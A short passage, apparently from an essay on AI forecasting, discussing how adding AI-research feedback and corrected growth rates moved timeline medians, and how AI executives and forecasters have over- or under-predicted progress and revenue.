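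Leaving out the feedback from AI speeding up AI research matters most for the 2026 forecasts, because before then AI was doing too little of the research to speed it up much. Revisions to Cotra's first model give a rough idea of how much feedback matters compared with growth rates. Davidson added feedback to the model in 2023, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox then corrected the growth rates, which moved it to 2030.

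The executives of AI companies have mostly erred in the other direction, predicting progress sooner than it came. Todd's rough rule is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged unlikely. Todd himself may have overcorrected on revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and in July OpenAI and Anthropic together were at $100 billion. Ramez Naam would also count the time-horizon charts among the predictions that ran ahead of events.
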